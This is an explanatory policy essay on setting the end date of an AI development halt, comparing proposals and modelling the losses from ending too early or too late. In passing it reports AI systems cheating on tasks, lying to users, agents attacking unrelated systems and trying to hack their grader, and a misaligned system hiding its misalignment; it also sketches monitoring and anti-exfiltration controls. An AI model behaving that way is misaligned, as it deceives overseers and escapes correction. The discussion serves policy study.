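# Setting the End Date of an AI Halt When Nobody Knows How Hard Alignment Is

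## What an end date decides, and which dates have been proposed

An AI halt is a binding national or international stop on developing AI systems more capable than those that exist. Its advocates want time for alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. This is hard because an automated training process, rather than a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions of numerical weights that determine a modern system's behaviour. Nobody can be certain how the system will act in situations unlike its training, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The larger fear is that a superintelligence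 (AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks) with the wrong goals might permanently take control from humanity.

Research will never bring that risk to exactly zero, so a halt has to aim for adequate alignment, the point at which the remaining risk of resuming development is low enough to accept. People dispute how low that is. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and note that governments take strict precautions against far less likely accidents, such as those in the nuclear industry. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never building superintelligence would be worse than "even a moderate existential risk".

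Alignment difficulty is the amount of research, and therefore time, needed to align AI adequately. It depends partly on how much risk one will accept. Two people who agree on the science will name different end dates if one accepts a 5% risk and the other insists on 0.1%.

### Dates, conditions and unlimited halts

An end date is a calendar date, fixed when the halt begins, on which the restrictions lapse unless governments renew them. Lawmakers can instead set a condition for ending the halt, or give it unlimited duration. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 does both. It would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Officials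 could put those rules in place even if alignment were still inadequate.

The choice between an end date, a condition and an unlimited halt determines who has to act. With an end date, companies may resume when the date arrives if governments do nothing. With a condition, the halt continues until someone shows that the condition has been met. With an unlimited halt, whoever wants to resume has to obtain a new political decision.

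It also determines what the government has to be good at. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, lists three abilities that safe development needs. "Safety progress" is the ability to develop new capabilities safely, "risk evaluation" is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be, and "capability restraint" is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A halt is a blunt form of capability restraint. Anyone who sets an end date for it is forecasting safety progress, possibly years ahead. A halt that ends when a condition is met depends less on that forecast and more on risk evaluation, because somebody must be able to tell when alignment is adequate.

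### The two errors

A date can be wrong in either direction.

| Error | What is lost | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Ending too early:** restrictions lapse before alignment is adequate | Human control over AI; at worst, everyone alive and all later generations | Not after AI has taken control. Before that, governments could reimpose the halt if they saw the danger in time |
| **Ending too late:** restrictions continue after alignment is adequate | Lives and welfare that safe advanced AI would have saved or improved in the extra years, and protection from other dangers | The deaths, no. The delay, yes, unless the restrictions have become permanent in practice |

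Medicine illustrates the second loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes of a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If advanced AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, many people would die this way in every year of needless delay.

Either error could be permanent, since a halt might never lift. People who take the same stakes seriously disagree about how likely that is. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of underregulation. Grace also sees little risk that a stopped industry would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. wolajacy, by contrast, argues that heavy investment drives current progress, that investors are easily scared off,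 and that a pause would probably cause a long slump that the field would struggle to recover from. The disagreement is partly about values and partly about the factual question of whether a halted industry would revive.

### Choosing before anyone knows

The difficulty of alignment is a clear case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities to use. Nobody has an equivalent of a life insurer's mortality table, which other insurers would accept even though it cannot show when a given customer will die.

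The published risk estimates are of little help in choosing an end date, because they describe the chance of disaster and can't be converted into a number of years of research. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming that someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said 20% that year, and Amodei has said 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong". Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the AI companies' alignment plans might work. But according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, there is no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level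 to superhuman. A planner who shares this view can't rule out that alignment is easy or that it is very hard.

The government has to pick the end date before it knows how hard alignment is, because the research that would reveal the difficulty takes place during the halt. It could delay the halt until it knew, but companies would keep building more capable systems in the meantime, and Scher and colleagues stress that the field has no reliable way to predict when those systems will become dangerous.

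The difficulty of alignment may still be partly unknown when a halt ends. The same researchers expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, which a halt forbids anyone to reach. On the end date, officials might have a method that works on every existing system and still not know whether it will work on the next one.

### The durations proposed

The best-known proposal is for six months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that this did not mean a ban on all AI research or on products already in use. According to the announcement carried by PR Newswire (2023), the time was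 for writing protocols that would make powerful systems more accurate and transparent. That purpose does not explain why the pause should last six months in particular, and few people defended the number.

Later that year, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought AI dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, by Scott Alexander, reports that the organisers could not find one participant to argue for the six-month pause. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so progress might come in one jump when it ended. Amodei adds that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

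Amodei's own figure, from September 2026, is "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Amodei believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they spent that time on alignment, and argues that today's models, unlike those of 2023, are rich material for study. This explains why extra time would be useful now, but not why one or two years would be enough and five would be too many.

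Amodei proposes pacing rather than a halt. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would have enough time to align and safeguard each model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The year or two is therefore a delay that slower development might produce, and writing it into law as an end date would change the proposal.

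The length of a restriction can differ a good deal from the delay it produces. Amodei suggests requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports median estimates from the group's modelling. That rule would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months, though this estimate comes from a very wide distribution. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

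Lifland wants much more time, with "many years of slowdown" that would start with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a negotiated deal with China. The reason is that Lifland and colleagues do not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the work. They set a goal instead of a date: to prevent existentially dangerous AI until developers know "with high confidence" how to build it safely.

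In July 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario recommends this course, which it calls Plan A. Thomas Larsen, one of its writers, spoke of development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026). Only part of that decade resembles a halt. The two governments set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans while AI systems of that level work on alignment under safeguards.

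In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only personally, gives four reasons for not taking longer than roughly a decade. The greatest danger is that the agreement falls apart, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A government might also have hidden some of its chips; the AI Futures Project puts the untraceable share at about 1.5% and calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, so dangerous training eventually becomes possible on hardware nobody can track. Fourth, other threats, such as engineered pandemics, keep accumulating while AI waits. None of these reasons is an estimate of how long alignment takes, and Alexander says that superintelligence follows so soon after 2040 in the scenario "just for narrative flow".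 If the trusted AI systems of that year said they needed until 2100 to be sure, Alexander would give them that time.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan for policymakers, proposes twenty years. Its first phase consists of laws and institutions meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for that long. Later phases add international bodies, to keep the controls from collapsing, and a science of AI that people can control. The plan's summary presents twenty years as the time the measures should hold, but gives no reason for choosing it over ten or forty.

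Scher and colleagues go furthest and argue their case most fully. Article XV of their draft agreement, published in November 2025, gives the halt unlimited duration. The parties hold a review conference every three years, and a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a level that several models of 2025 had already passed. They expect the halt to last "potentially decades". Conditions for lifting it might include a years-long record of solved problems in alignment and an established consensus that the field's methods work on superintelligence.

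They concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but it also might not be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt and let leaders shorten it, because experts disagree so widely about how hard alignment is. They add that leaders will want years to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power even if alignment turns out to be easy. This is a good argument for keeping a long halt available, but it does not establish a specific length.

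One widely signed statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence but does not specify its length. The Future of Life Institute released the statement on 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) contains the full wording. Signatories want governments to keep the prohibition in force until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. They disagree about whether this is a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasts it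 with the temporary pause of 2023. The requirement for public support also has little to do with how hard alignment is, since the public could still withhold support after scientists were satisfied.

### Why the proposals differ

Among the people who give their reasons, those who expect alignment to be harder ask for a longer halt. Amodei hopes for a year or two and believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks a year or two is too short and wants many years. Scher and colleagues describe alignment research as a young field that has made little progress on a probably difficult problem, and they plan for decades.

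Much of the gap comes from disagreement about whether AI systems can do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues identify this as a key focus of Anthropic's alignment team, and if it works, a great deal of research could be done in a short delay. Lifland accepts that it might work but calls the companies' plans "nebulous". Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems will be both capable enough to solve the problem and safe enough to rely on.

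David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, came away convinced that the "vast majority" of the disagreements were about predictions, not values. Those optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, while most of the pessimists seemed open to evidence that particular systems were safe. Astral Codex Ten quotes this as encouraging, because people who disagree about predictions can in principle learn who was right. But the participants already had much in common, and wolajacy was willing to accept a moderate risk of extinction, which shows that some disagreement about values remains.

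The choice of end date also depends on beliefs about enforcement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Some participants in the 2023 debate based the length of a pause on the size of the lead, proposing to stop for just under two years if a rival was two years behind. Lifland argues that the halt has to be international because alignment needs far more time than the American lead allows. A government that can bind only its own companies might therefore choose a date six months away even if it agrees with MIRI about how hard alignment is.

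## Estimating what is lost if the halt ends too early

Whatever end date a government chooses, alignment may still be inadequate when it arrives. The expected loss from that error is the product of three quantities:

expected loss = p × q × S

The expected loss from ending the halt too early is p × q × S, where p is the chance that alignment is inadequate on the end date, q is the chance of catastrophe if companies resume development while it is inadequate, and S is the size of the loss if the catastrophe happens. If p is 60% and q is 50%, the expected loss is 30% of S. The formula leaves out the risk that remains once alignment is adequate, because that risk is by definition low enough to accept.

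Alignment research during the halt lowers p. The value of q depends largely on how fast companies move afterwards, how closely anyone watches their systems, and whether the government could stop them again. The halt itself might raise q, for instance if companies have built up so much computing power by the end date that progress is faster than before. In the second part of the essay on pacing, Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. The same end date could therefore be reckless or reasonable, depending on the rules that apply once the halt ends.

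Two people can also disagree about p while agreeing about the danger. The one who accepts less risk will call alignment inadequate in more situations and so will have a higher p. But in many of the extra situations alignment only just falls short and q is low, so the product of p and q may be about the same. Arguing about the product is usually more helpful than arguing about whether alignment is "solved".

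### An error that nobody can correct

If officials are still unsure on the end date, they can extend the halt for a year and decide again, but they won't get that chance if they let it lapse and AI takes control. This is why Carlsmith wants governments to start "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Carlsmith considers the case for having that option quite strong, even after accounting for what people alive today would lose from delay.

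Waiting helps only if the extra time changes what officials know or can do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the best alignment method has a fatal flaw, so resuming immediately carries a 30% risk. If officials instead test the method for a year, with an even chance of exposing the flaw if it exists, and resume only if the tests find nothing, the risk of resuming with the flaw falls to 15%. If the tests had no chance of exposing the flaw, officials would wait a year and then take the same 30% risk.

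A government may not be able to extend the halt, either. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by an *AI 2040* co-author, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Choosing an early date and counting on extending it later is risky because the other parties might refuse.

### What the risk estimates measure

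Most published estimates give a single number for the chance of catastrophe, which combines p and q. They usually assume that nobody halts development, so they are closest to estimates for a halt of zero length. They also describe different events.

Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that recruited many of its members for their records of accuracy, asked eleven members several questions about AI and averaged their answers after dropping the highest and lowest. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%, according to *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, an online summary of the arguments. Other wordings produced medians of up to 10%. Irving (2026) gives a much higher figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* and stresses that it is not meant to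 be precise. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for a world that carries out the group's Plan A.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 25% (individual answers from 3% to 91.5%) | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes before AI is advanced enough |
| Samotsvety | 38% (from 4% to 98%) | Any existential catastrophe caused by AI, if someone develops AI that can replace human labour by 2070 |
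| Survey in *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Human extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |
| *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* | 80% | Anything short of a "great future", with no slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez and Cox | About 15% | Total catastrophe, even with Plan A |

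Samotsvety's 38% estimate is more relevant to choosing an end date than its 25% estimate, because the 25% includes futures in which nobody builds advanced AI by 2100, and companies are expected to resume building when the halt ends. But the 38% covers all existential catastrophes caused by AI, including those from deliberate misuse, and better alignment would prevent only some of them. The probability of a misaligned takeover alone, given that development resumes, should be lower.

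The 80% needs even more care because it includes every outcome outside the co-author's 20% chance of a great future, and a future could fall short of great without anyone losing control of AI. For example, a small group of people might seize power with AI that obeys them perfectly. The AI Futures Project treats this as a separate danger from loss of control, and doesn't expect humans to keep effective control of superintelligent systems if the present race continues.

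The estimates also depend on who makes them. Samotsvety has close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI risk as a priority. The five forecasters who were not highly engaged in the movement before joining Samotsvety gave lower estimates than the full group, 14% instead of 25% and 23% instead of 38%. Five people are too few to be conclusive, but the difference suggests that a high estimate partly reflects which people a group attracts. The surveyed researchers were a much broader group, though most had probably spent far less time on the question. The forecasts and the survey date from 2022 and 2023, before the AI agents of 2026 existed.

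Estimates of the risk without a halt therefore range from about 5% to 50% or more, and better averaging won't resolve the disagreement because the estimates rest on different models of the problem. A planner can still use the range to test a proposed date. If a halt would be worthwhile even at 5%, the dispute over the higher estimates affects only how long it should last.

### What a year of halted time buys

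Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that alignment research would stagnate during one. Engineers get complex systems right by testing them and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would have confined researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well. As evidence, Belrose cited the period before GPT-3 came out in 2020. Alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments, most of which Belrose judged to have achieved little. Belrose expected a pause to bring another such "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

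The comparison with research before 2020 is weaker now than it was in 2023, because researchers in a halt that began today would keep every existing model, including capable ones of a kind nobody had before 2020. Amodei shares Belrose's doubts about a pause in 2023 but calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In one incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Researchers can investigate why this happens and test remedies without building anything more capable.

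Belrose and Amodei agree that the value of a halt depends on which models researchers have. If they are right, a halt should be most productive in its first years and less so once researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing models.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives other reasons why years are a poor measure of progress. Research on one kind of AI may not apply to the next. If the world had halted development before the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, researchers might have had to discard most of their findings when it arrived. Time is also more useful if developers can accept a "safety tax", the essay's term for a loss of efficiency in exchange for safety. For example, many current models write out their reasoning in words that people can read and check. A model that reasoned in raw numbers might be more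 efficient, but countries in a verified slowdown could agree to ban such models and use more computing power instead.

The largest gains might come from AI systems that do the research. The essay suggests that solving alignment well enough could take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. Kokotajlo tells Rodriguez and Cox that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough, but that a few years might be with a billion aligned AI researchers, each as able as a human expert and thinking a hundred times faster. Astral Codex Ten describes how Plan A would try to get AI systems to help with the research before anyone fully trusted them. The systems would work in guarded data centres with connections too slow for a model to copy itself out, while AI systems from rival companies and countries monitored them.

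If existing systems are too weak to do most of the alignment research, a strict halt would ban the more capable systems that are most promising for that work. If existing systems are good enough, or nearly so, even a short halt could greatly increase the amount of alignment research. Suppose that a company would otherwise have ten weeks between getting AI systems capable of research and building something far more dangerous, and would devote 7% of its resources to safety in that time. If a halt gave it two years and it devoted 70%, it would put ten times the effort into safety for about ten times as long, and so do about a hundred times as much work.

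In an essay, a co-author of *AI 2040* roughly estimates a 20% chance of a great future with no slowdown. Ten years of crude limits on computing power, with no exception for safety research, would raise the chance to 50%, and ten years of following Plan A well would raise it to 95%. Each year adds an average of three percentage points under the crude limits and 7.5 under Plan A. An AI halt is closer to the crude limits, since it forbids the controlled increases in capability that Plan A allows. These are one person's estimates, and Kokotajlo is more pessimistic. The 95% figure leaves 5% for every outcome short of great, while Kokotajlo gives about 15% to total catastrophe alone.

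Several of the most basic debates about AI safety remain open, and Irving believes we can't expect to settle them "until it's too late to change course". One possible reason, from Kokotajlo, is that a misaligned system that understood its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so researchers would lack the quick and reliable feedback that engineers normally depend on. Irving concludes that we should pause now, without waiting for agreement. A halt would delay the moment when it is too late, but it might not settle these debates, particularly if they concern systems that nobody is allowed to build. Officials could therefore reach the end date with roughly the same p, despite many more research papers.

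### The shape of the risk curve

Even people who agree that a halt is productive may disagree about which years help most. A simple example shows why. Suppose that safe AI depends on solving a single problem, and that the chance of having solved it after x years of halted time is

f = 1 − 1/2^(1+x/10)

If the chance of safely resuming AI development starts at 50%, and each decade of the halt cuts the remaining chance of failure in half, the first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 12.5. This assumes a constant rate of alignment progress, meaning that each year of the halt cuts the risk of resuming by the same proportion, here about 7%.

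Now suppose there are four such problems and resuming is safe only if researchers have solved all of them. If the problems are independent, the chance that researchers have solved all four is f⁴.

| Length of halt | One problem (f) | Four problems (f⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With four problems, the second decade adds about 27 percentage points to the chance of success, slightly more than the 25 added by the first. Progress on one problem helps little while the other three are probably unsolved, and helps more as the others become more likely to be solved. A two-year halt raises the chance of success from 6% to only 10%, and a five-year halt raises it to 17%. The years around the tenth add the most, about 2.9 points each, compared with 1.9 for the first year.

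The effect grows with the number of problems. With ten problems, the chances of success after 0, 10, 20 and 30 years are about 0.1%, 6%, 26% and 52%, so the third decade adds the most. Someone like Lifland, who thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, might see the situation this way.

On the one-problem curve, each year is worth less than the one before, so a government can sensibly end the halt once the benefits of another year no longer outweigh the drawbacks. On the four-problem curve, the same test can end the halt too early, because a government might see that the first year barely helped and give up just as the years were becoming more valuable. It would have accepted the drawbacks of a two-year halt and still faced a 90% chance of failure.

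The example depends heavily on the assumption that the problems are independent. If one discovery would solve several of them at once, the curve moves back toward the one-problem shape. The example also assumes that solving three of the four problems is no better than solving none, which is too pessimistic if leaving the fourth unsolved would cause only a limited disaster. Nobody has measured the 50% starting chance or the ten-year halving time.

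The curve could also steepen or flatten over time. If AI systems become able to do most of the research, progress might be slow until then and very fast afterwards. If Belrose is right about stagnation, the curve flattens once researchers run out of things to learn from existing models. Both could be true, in which case progress would be slow at first, then fast, then very slow. Lengthening the halt would then improve safety up to a point, after which extra years would add almost none.

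### Whose losses count

The third factor, S, depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only people who already exist matter, so the worst loss is about eight billion lives. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future. If humanity survives for another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time and each living 80 years, a hundred trillion people will live in that period. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is then worth 80 million lives in expectation on the person-affecting view and a trillion on the impersonal view.

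With numbers like these, the impersonal view favours a long halt as long as each year still reduces the risk a little and the halt doesn't create comparable risks of its own. A year that cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 100 billion future lives in expectation. The harm to people alive now from the delay could hardly outweigh that.

The person-affecting view can lead to a very different answer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Everyone now alive will eventually die, and safe superintelligence might give them much longer and better lives. Bostrom's models, which include progress on safety and differences in the quality of life before and after superintelligence, suggest that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving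 extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier still.

Bostrom uses this stance for the analysis but doesn't endorse it all things considered. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter defends it as close to what people care about, since people are having fewer children and nearly all political debate concerns the living. Another finds it about as useful as adopting a sociopath's viewpoint. The first commenter's evidence is about how people behave, which doesn't settle what a government should count when its decision could prevent all later generations from existing.

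Ending the halt too early can still be a large loss on the person-affecting view. A 30% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 2.4 billion existing people. Most people alive today have decades left, and many of them could wait several years for better odds, unlike a single elderly patient who might reasonably accept almost any gamble on a cure.

The two views also weigh catastrophes differently. Suppose AI takes permanent control but, on average, half of humanity survives. On the person-affecting view, this is a little over half as bad as extinction, depending on how the survivors live. On the impersonal view, it could be nearly as bad as extinction, because humans would lose their influence over the entire future. Someone who cares most about that future may also want researchers to solve more problems before development resumes, including how to stop a few people from using obedient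 AI to rule everyone else. The four-problem curve is a closer fit for that person, while the one-problem curve may be closer for someone who mainly wants existing people to survive.

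## Estimating what is lost if the halt ends too late

If a halt runs a few years longer than alignment requires, people lose what safe advanced AI would have given them in those years. If the halt never ends, they may lose everything advanced AI could bring. The expected loss has a term for each case:

expected loss = c × D + r × L

Here c is the loss from each year of delay, D is the number of years the halt is expected to continue after alignment is adequate, r is the chance that the halt never ends, and L is the loss if it never does. A long delay can make the expected loss from delay (c × D) large, but the expected loss from a permanent halt (r × L) can be larger even when r is only a few per cent.

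### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, or about 62 million a year. Advanced AI would not prevent all of these deaths, and it would take time to prevent any. New treatments have to pass clinical trials, and health systems then have to deliver them to billions of people.

The slow start affects who dies because of a delay and when they die, but not how many. Suppose safe advanced AI would eventually prevent 80% of deaths, with the share rising from zero by four percentage points a year for twenty years. If a halt delays the start by a year, the share is four points lower in each of those twenty years, which means 2.5 million extra deaths a year and about 50 million in total. The total would be the same if AI prevented 80% of deaths from its first day.

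People could go on using existing AI during a halt, so a delay would lose only the benefits that advanced AI would add. If existing AI could prevent 10% of deaths by itself, a year's delay would lose 43 million lives instead of 50 million. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level general intelligence would lower death rates quickly, because their treatments would face the same trials and slow delivery.

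A breakthrough against ageing, with or without AI, would greatly reduce the loss from waiting. In one of Bostrom's examples, people learn that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

| Share of deaths that advanced AI would prevent, beyond what existing AI prevents | Lives lost per year of delay | Chance of killing everyone alive that has the same expected loss |
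|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 0.08% |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.4% |
| 80% | 50 million | 0.6% |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.8% |

The last column gives rough values for the background hazard, m, the yearly chance during the halt of losing what safe advanced AI would have saved. If we count only the lives of existing people, another year of halt is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than m. Even with the value of m in the bottom row, a cut of one percentage point is enough.

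Bostrom's models use a much higher hazard of one in 40, or 2.5% a year, because the average person has about 40 years left to live. At that rate 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. The real number is lower because the world's population is young and most of its deaths are decades away. For a halt of a few years, 0.8% is a better upper estimate. The 2.5% rate becomes more realistic for a halt of several decades, as today's population grows old.

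### Lost prosperity and other dangers

People who survive the delay also lose out, because they spend those years with today's incomes and illnesses. Some economic models imply that AI could make people richer by several orders of magnitude by doing work that now requires human labour.

In a far more modest case, safe AI would make everyone's life twice as good. Each of eight billion people would then lose the equivalent of one year of life at today's quality for every year of delay, or eight billion years in total. The 50 million deaths would be a smaller loss if AI would have given each person who died only 20 more years, since those years, at twice today's quality, are worth two billion of today's. But if AI could reverse ageing, so that people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, Bostrom calculates that they would live about 1,400 years on average. The loss from the same 50 million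 deaths would then be 140 billion of today's years. How much is lost to a delay therefore depends mainly on whether advanced AI would cure ageing or only treat some of the diseases that come with it.

Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that advanced AI might have reduced, such as engineered pandemics, war and the misuse of existing AI. Suppose these dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, and safe advanced AI would remove that chance. A year's delay then loses eight million existing lives in expectation, far fewer than the number of people who die of ordinary causes in a year. On the impersonal view, with a hundred trillion future people at stake, the expected loss is 100 billion lives. A year of halt that lowered the risk from AI by only 0.1 percentage points would gain nothing on that view, because the added risk from other dangers would cancel the reduction.

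### Who loses most from waiting

A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.3% chance of dying during a five-year halt, based on the death rates Bostrom gives. A gravely ill person with a 10% chance of dying each year has a 41% chance of dying before it ends. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick lose most from delay, along with the poor, who have more to gain from abundance and less comfort to risk. According to Bostrom, people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

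The young, on the other hand, lose most if the halt ends too early and AI kills everyone. Any end date therefore favours some age groups over others, even if everyone agrees about the risks. Concern for family doesn't clearly favour a longer or shorter halt, because grandparents may want a longer one for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want a shorter one for their grandparents' sake.

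Bostrom rejects the view that people have had a full life by about seventy and that losing later years is therefore much less bad, partly because many old people evidently disagree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

### How a temporary halt could become permanent

Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium might harden into "a de facto permaban", or that governments might keep extending it without ever calling it permanent. One participant in the 2023 debate on pausing AI, who opposed a long pause, saw a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions with no fixed expiry date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could also do this by writing an open-ended ban into law or by setting rules so strict that nobody could comply.

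That estimate includes a restriction that lasts fifteen years and then ends, so it is not the chance of a permanent halt. The same participant did not find it particularly plausible that AI would never be built. The estimate also excludes any halt that ends on its original end date. It is still a reason to worry that a halt could last far longer than intended, which is the first step in entrenchment, in which a temporary restriction becomes permanent or very hard to lift.

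**Enforcement bodies.** An international halt needs inspectors, chip registries and licensing offices. Ministers would ask the people who work there whether it was safe to resume, and those people would lose their jobs if the answer was yes. They would also worry about being blamed for approving a disastrous resumption, whereas nobody could identify the patients who died because of an extra year's delay. Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI might also support an extension, as might companies that sold existing systems and didn't want to compete with better ones. An end date weakens these groups somewhat, because they have to win a vote to renew the halt instead of just preventing a vote to end it.

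**Lost investment and skills.** The long slump that wolajacy expects would begin with investors, who were frightened by the recent crisis around Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. If a pause drove them away, AI would advance only through the slow improvement of chips.

That force may be enough to eventually restart development. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If it halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $40 million in twenty years, and far more organisations could afford it. Prices would fall more slowly if the halt also restricted chip-making, or if chip companies cut their research for lack of customers. Even so, wolajacy's argument gives more reason to expect a slow restart than no restart.

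Governments could also reduce the loss of skills. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how a single company could pause by moving its researchers to alignment and product work instead of firing them. Governments could encourage companies to do the same during a national halt, and sales of existing systems would help pay for it.

**A growing jump in capabilities.** The participant who gave the 10% to 50% estimate argued that progress in chips and algorithms stockpiled during a halt could cause a jump in capabilities when it ended. Governments would foresee this and might extend the halt, which would make the next jump larger. wolajacy expects almost the opposite, that the industry would be too weak to restart. A government therefore needs to track both chip production and investment during the halt, because a sudden surge and a long slump call for different preparations.

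**Norms.** After several decades, few people would remember AI development as a normal activity, and some might regard the halt as natural. As evidence that political attitudes persist, the same participant pointed to East Germans, who are still more likely than other Germans to vote for socialist politicians. But these attitudes outlived the East German state, so the example doesn't show that attitudes keep a system in place.

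Whoever enforced a strict worldwide halt would control most of the world's supply of AI chips. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that such a regime could create a permanent authoritarian society, especially if governments set it up while democracy was weakening. Carlsmith supports restraint but worries most about international schemes that concentrate power.

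Enforcement would probably have to become stricter over time. Even if a treaty made chips about ten times as expensive, falling prices could cancel the increase within a decade or so. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needed, and Carlsmith notes that governments find research on algorithms much harder to monitor than computing power. Keeping a halt in force for many decades could therefore require surveillance of ordinary scientific work. Critics reply that people and states would abandon the halt before accepting a police state. If they are right, the halt is unlikely to become permanent in this way, but it might collapse before alignment is adequate.

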